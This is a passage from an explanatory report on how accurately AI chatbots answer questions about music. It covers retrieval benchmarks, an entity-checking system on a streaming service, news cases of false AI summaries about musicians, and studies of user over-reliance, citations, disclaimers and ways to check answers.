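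With search and re-ranking, Qwen3 8B rose from 34 to 43 percent on TrustMus and Llama 3.1 8B from 36 to 43 percent. After the same adjustment for guessing, Qwen's score rose from about 12 to about 24 percent. *MUST-RAG* (Kwon, Doh and Nam, 2025), an earlier version of the project, reports that GPT-4o scored 53 percent from memory alone. So a small model with search scored higher than a larger model answering from memory when the collection was sure to contain the answers, but lower when the answers came from another source.

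*MUST-RAG* also breaks down the results for Llama by subject, using a smaller version of the collection and no re-ranking. Search raised the score from 24 to 40 percent on questions about instruments and technology, but lowered it from 36 to 33 percent on questions about people. Each subject has only 100 questions, so the three-point drop could easily be due to chance, but search didn't help much with questions about people.

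Llama improved only from 41 to 44 percent on questions about genres, forms and theory. These questions are largely historical, so the scores don't show whether a model can do music theory. One asks what the 17th-century theorist Christoph Bernhard described as "harmonic counterpoint". A model has to remember or look up that answer, whereas it could work out the notes of a chord from the rules.

#### What these tests leave out

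Neither ArtistMus nor TrustMus measures how well a chatbot keeps up with change. The ArtistMus questions and passages come from the same copy of Wikipedia, so neither changes when an artist releases another album. The multiple-choice format also can't show whether a model would make up an answer, because the model has to pick one of four options.

The models are also old. Today's largest models have probably learned more about little-known artists, so search would help less with questions about them. Search should still help most with questions about lists and totals that change.

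### Checking names against a catalogue

Before a chatbot can look up the right facts, it has to work out which artist or song the user means. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Melo*, describe an assistant that does this on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service with hundreds of millions of users. Melo builds playlists from typed requests. If the request is simply "Africa", the user probably wants the song by Toto, but most text containing that word is about the continent, so a language model may treat the request as unrelated to music.

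Melo has three checks against such mistakes. First, the software looks up each possible name in the catalogue, which shows whether it belongs to an artist or a song, whether the music is available, and roughly how popular it is. The model then has written instructions for weighing this evidence, such as to flag a short, ambiguous name instead of silently choosing one meaning. Finally, ordinary code rejects plans that match known mistakes, such as treating the word "play" as part of a title.

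The researchers tested the checks on requests that named an artist, song or similar item, from a set of 298. They ran each request three times, using the 2026 model Kimi K2.5.

| Checks in use | Requests misidentified |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% |
| Lookup and instructions | 10.8% |
| Lookup, instructions and code | 9.6% |

All three together cut the errors by 7.8 percentage points. The paper describes the instructions as the largest single contribution, but by its figures the instructions removed 2.6 points and the catalogue lookup removed 4.0. The checks also added about two seconds to each of the two steps where they run.

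Wang and colleagues deliberately filled the set with ambiguous names and complicated requests, all in the style of a Chinese music service, so the 17.4 percent doesn't measure how often Melo would misunderstand an ordinary listener. Most of the errors without checks were also blank results, which are annoying but don't leave the user believing something false, as a confident wrong name could.

Melo can also give misleading results when every name is correct. When a search returns too few songs, the software may drop some of the user's conditions and try again. For example, someone asked for slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers. The first search found nothing, so the software dropped the decade, the language, the tempo and the requirement for female singers, and the second search returned twenty tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock. In a manual check of requests that got results this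 way, 23 percent had lost a core condition. For a playlist, this may be better than returning nothing, as the researchers argue. But if a user asks a chatbot for albums from the 1960s and gets a list that includes later ones, the answer is wrong unless it says that the date condition was dropped.

### False statements about musicians

News outlets have documented false AI-written statements about several musicians. These cases show different ways a search can go wrong, but not how common such errors are, because reporters are more likely to hear about an error when it involves a famous person or a serious accusation.

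Futurism's *Shoot and Miss* reported that Google's AI summary credited the singer-songwriter MJ Lenderman with 14 Grammys, when he had won none. The source was a single tweet congratulating Lenderman on a "record 14 Grammy wins", apparently as a joke. This was a copied error, like the one in the summary of the nonexistent *Encanto* sequel. The summary also left out the Grammy nomination he was involved in as a guest on Waxahatchee's "Right Back to It".

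In July 2026 Lorde complained about Spotify's About the Song feature, which gives AI-written summaries of articles about a track. The summary for her song "Current Affairs" described a scene from her concerts in which she undresses while a dancer pours water on her. Lorde wrote that this was "not the song I did that in", and Far Out's *Lorde slams new AI-generated Spotify feature* identified the right one as "GRWM". The summary cited a concert review on an Australian music site. Spotify removed the summary and said its information came from articles across the internet, according to TechRadar's *Pop singer Lorde slammed Spotify’s AI ‘About the Song’ feature* (2026). These statements don't show whether the reviewer named the wrong song or the software misread the review.

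Human writers make this kind of mistake too. MusicRadar's *Hey Spotify, I'm going to go out on a limb*, an article about the Lorde episode, calls her 2025 album *Ultrasound*. The album is *Virgin*, and *Ultrasound* was the name of the tour. A chatbot that found the article while answering a question about her albums could repeat the error and cite a respectable music site as its source.

A much more serious case involved Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning Canadian fiddler. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, cancelled his concert because of a Google AI summary. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reported that, according to MacIsaac, the summary described him as convicted of sexual assault and other crimes and listed on the national sex offender registry. All of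 this was false, and MacIsaac said the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation publicly apologised and acknowledged that it had acted on incorrect information.

If that explanation is right, the articles may have been accurate about the other man. None of them supported the claim about the fiddler, so the answer was invented, even though its details came from real pages. A newer model or a fresher page would not necessarily have prevented the error, because the software needed to recognise that the articles were about someone else.

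MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million dollars, arguing that the company had published the statement itself instead of pointing to other people's pages. Google had said in December that it uses such mistakes to improve its system. MacIsaac said that month that Google had apologised, but in his lawsuit he said it had not, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. He ended the case on 29 July 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026), so no court ruled on whether Google was responsible.

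A catalogue check like Melo's would probably not have caught this error. It would have confirmed that Ashley MacIsaac is a real musician, but a music catalogue doesn't show which MacIsaac a crime report describes. Identifying the right person requires comparing details such as first name, age, home town and occupation, and leaving the claim out if they don't match. Soundslice could make ChatGPT's false claim true by building the missing feature, but a person falsely accused of a crime can only deny it. MacIsaac told reporters that he had been afraid to go on stage.

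## When users trust the answers too much

The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert because it believed a false AI summary. This is over-reliance, or accepting a wrong answer, and the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct one, is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

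Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of using a particular answer. A person can distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because nothing else is available. High trust isn't necessarily an error. Suppose a chatbot gives three people the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| | Trusting user | Wary user | Discerning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 60 | 85 |
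| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Total mistakes | 10 | 32 | 8 |

The trusting user accepts everything and makes 10 mistakes, while the wary user makes 32. Accepting a wrong answer would have to do nearly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one for the wary user to do better overall. But the trusting user accepts every error the chatbot makes, which means 40 mistakes on a subject where only 60 of 100 answers are right.

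The simplest measure of reliance, how often people agree with the AI, doesn't show whether the AI influenced them, because they may have already believed the same thing. Many experimenters therefore ask people to answer alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answers.

### Why outdated answers are easy to believe

On 20 May, "They have made four studio albums" reads just as well as the correct sentence with "five". The chatbot may also correctly list the four titles and their release dates. A fan might find the title of an invented album odd, but the only error in an outdated list is that it is presented as complete. A user who remembers the old number will also take the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

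A chatbot writes each reply afresh, so old information looks new. An old magazine page has other old articles around it, and perhaps a publication date, to show its age. A reply based on that page may have neither.

Someone who asks only once also never sees that the answer varies and has no reason to suspect it. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the country with the highest life expectancy. ChatGPT sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong, the correct answer for 2023. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) warns that people can also get different answers from different AI search systems without knowing it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people researched consumer products. Those with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low.

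Users don't reliably feel doubt when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers gave people an AI assistant to help them answer questions about videos. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51 percent of participants accepted them without checking the video. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the assistant was giving false answers.

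### Surveys of use and trust

In September 2025 the consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 British adults and separately tested six AI tools. It published both results that November in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. The survey found that 51 percent of respondents used AI to search the web. Of those users, 47 percent trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65 percent among frequent users. About one in five respondents always or often relied on AI for medical advice, one in six for financial advice and one in eight for legal advice.

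For the test, researchers put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to each tool, and experts marked the answers. The scores out of 100 were:

| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so Which? adjusted that score.

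One question was how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake, but ChatGPT and Copilot missed it and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

Which? calls the results a "worrying mismatch" between trust and quality. They are worrying, but the survey and the scores measure different things. The scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so ChatGPT's score of 64 doesn't mean that 64 percent of its answers were right. The survey measured attitudes, and someone who trusts AI to a "reasonable" extent may still check important answers. A more specific problem is that 34 percent of respondents believed AI draws on authoritative sources, while Google's AI Overview relied on a three-year-old Reddit discussion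 thread when asked about the best time to book flights.

AI use is also common in the United States. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which at least 46 percent of Americans said they use AI tools to find information. These surveys are more than a year old, and the models have changed since.

### What explanations and sources do

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured which answers people accept. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered each question correctly. With each question, participants saw a prepared reply from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants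 weren't told this. Each reply had an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so they raised both appropriate reliance and over-reliance. With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although they still accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones. Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. The percentages therefore exaggerate over-reliance on ordinary questions.

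The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, half the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people got 52.6 percent of the questions right with sources alone and 51.5 percent with sources and explanations. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, the figures would be 69 and 74 percent. The two formats would work equally well if the chatbot were right about 57 percent of the time. Most chatbots do better than that on most subjects, so leaving out explanations would usually do more harm than good.

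Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still accepted 70 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83 percent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

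The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested what happens when links are bad. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, mainly on public policy. Adding links made people trust the answers more and be more willing to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

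Links significantly raised trust for three of the nine queries, including one on government policy to fight inflation, but not for the one on how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral measured how credible people found the answers, not whether they accepted a false fact. Their result still helps to interpret the Theta experiment. A link can make an answer seem more credible even if nobody opens it, but readers can only use it to catch an error if they read the page and the page is right.

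### How often people open the cited pages

In everyday searches, people hardly ever open the pages that an AI answer cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview in only 1 percent of visits to search pages that had one.

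They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with an overview and 16 percent of visits without one. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and individual habits, but the study was not an experiment, so the overviews may not have caused all of the difference. Leaving without a click isn't always a sign of over-reliance, since someone who wants the chemical symbol for gold doesn't need to read further.

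People check more when researchers ask them to judge answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12 percent. In the Theta experiment, participants opened at least one source 26 percent of the time when they could. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud, the figure was 64 percent. Laboratory studies therefore probably overstate how often people check at home.

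Opening a source helped less than one might hope. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked also spent about a minute longer on each question. They may have been more careful people, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

### Three inferences that need another premise

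A citation shows that a chatbot's answer is current only if the cited page supports the answer and its content still applies on the date in question. Both conditions hold when the chatbot cites the band's own website, which lists a fifth album released on 10 May. If it cites the old magazine page on 20 May, that page's content no longer applies.

Getting the same answer twice suggests that it is right only if a wrong answer would probably have changed. A pure guess probably would change. If a model picks a stranger's birthday at random, the chance that it picks the same date twice is 1 in 365, so a repeated date suggests that the model wasn't just guessing. But a model can repeat an outdated answer every time. The second attempt also has to be in a new chat, so that the first answer can't influence it.

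A chatbot may change its answer because it has better information, but also because of chance, a worse search result or the user's own objection. Users can reasonably infer that the new answer is better if it points to something that explains the change, such as a release between the two questions, and they can confirm it.

### General warnings

Chatbot makers commonly display a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears with every answer, so it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it leads the trusting user in the first table to reject one answer in five at random. That user rejects 2 wrong answers but also 18 right ones, so total mistakes rise from 10 to 26.

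In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three remedies for over-reliance on 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer, another saw highlights on uncertain words, and a third got guidance without a direct answer. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to rely on the advice at the right times, and only on the logic questions.

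That exception may not carry over to album counts. A person can reread a logic question and find the flaw in the advice, but they can't work out by thinking that a band released a record last week. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out questions whose answers people either know or don't.

Making the notice more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner or not at all. How the disclaimer was displayed made no significant difference to how much influence people said it had. Some participants took it as a sign of honesty. But the study is weak evidence, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so many of them can't have understood the question as intended.

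The calculation behind the case against warnings assumes that users throw away any answer they doubt. If they look it up instead, a false alarm takes only a little time, which is worth it for a voting deadline or a dose of medicine. A warning is therefore most useful when it comes with an easy way to check, though the browsing data suggest that few people check even when it is easy.

### Stated uncertainty

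A warning attached only to doubtful answers should work better than a general one, but results so far are mixed. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw uncertainty shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

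Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. The other two formats didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to check less elsewhere, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. No format reliably improved accuracy. The questions were very hard for laypeople, which may have hidden a benefit, and the scores came from GPT-4o mini, an older model.

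In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting the AI's level of certainty lowered trust, even when some highlights marked high certainty. Users who react this way may reject the system's best-supported answers.

Outdated answers pose a further problem, because displaying a model's high confidence in them would reassure the user when a warning is most necessary.

### An "as of" date

If a user asks how many albums an artist has released, "Four, as of December 2025" is more informative than "I may be wrong". The date shows that the count may miss later albums, and it casts no doubt on facts that don't change, such as who wrote a song. In principle, dating the answer could reduce over-reliance on old album counts without making people reject good answers.

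The evidence that showing a date helps users is indirect. In a survey for *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people said a visible publication date was one of the things that matter when they judge health information. That suggests they would notice a date, but it doesn't establish that they would make better decisions. Links raise trust even when they are invalid, and dates might do the same. The date also has to be the latest one for which the source supports the answer, not the day the chatbot replied or its software copied the page.

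### Showing several answers

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement by asking 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three passages that the researchers had prepared from ChatGPT's output in 2023. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, and the incorrect ones named Germany.

When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's. They included 18 of the 19 who had been right at first and then read only wrong passages. When three passages disagreed two to one, 38 of 54 people switched to the majority's answer. People also thought less of the AI's ability when the passages disagreed. But the final question was part of a reading test on the passages, so some people may have reported what the text said without believing it.

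Showing readers two conflicting passages seemed to work better than showing them three. Conflict between two passages improved readers' understanding of the text, while conflict among three had no significant effect. Some readers who saw three went with the majority. One felt confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three passages had named it.

Other results are less encouraging. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing several replies had no significant effect on how people viewed the system. Some participants took disagreement among the replies as a sign of broad knowledge, especially when they had asked for advice. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people relied less on inconsistent replies than on consistent ones, but still agreed with the AI about 62 percent of the time. Showing several replies also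 doesn't help when they are all outdated in the same way.

Showing users the evidence itself is more promising. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full document, a few relevant passages from it, or another AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document and did about as well. With the AI's explanation, they were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. A passage from an old magazine would still contain the outdated answer "four", so passages help with outdated answers only if their dates are shown.

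These mixed results are typical. Among the experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, seven found that a remedy improved appropriate reliance, five found that one reduced it and six found no clear effect.

### Checking an answer that may have changed

The following checks take a few minutes at most. The example is still the band's album count.

1. **Ask for the items and their dates.** "List their studio albums with release dates, as of today" is better than "How many albums have they made?" The reply then shows where the list stops, and a fan may notice what is missing. It also reveals whether the chatbot has counted a live album.
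2. **Open the cited page.** Check that it contains the claim, then look for signs of its age. The newest item on the page is often more telling than the date at the top.
3. **Search for what would prove the answer wrong.** If the chatbot says four, search for a fifth album or for the band's name with "new album 2026".
4. **Go to whoever makes or announces the change.** The band or its record company will list a new album before the music database does.
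5. **Ask again in a new chat, without mentioning the first answer.** If the replies differ, at least one needs checking. If they agree, an outdated answer is still possible.

Which? similarly advises asking precise questions, looking at sources and getting a second opinion, and recommends consulting a professional for important legal, medical and financial decisions. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. The first check is probably enough to settle a pub argument about a band, but for a voting deadline it is quicker and safer to start with the election office's website.
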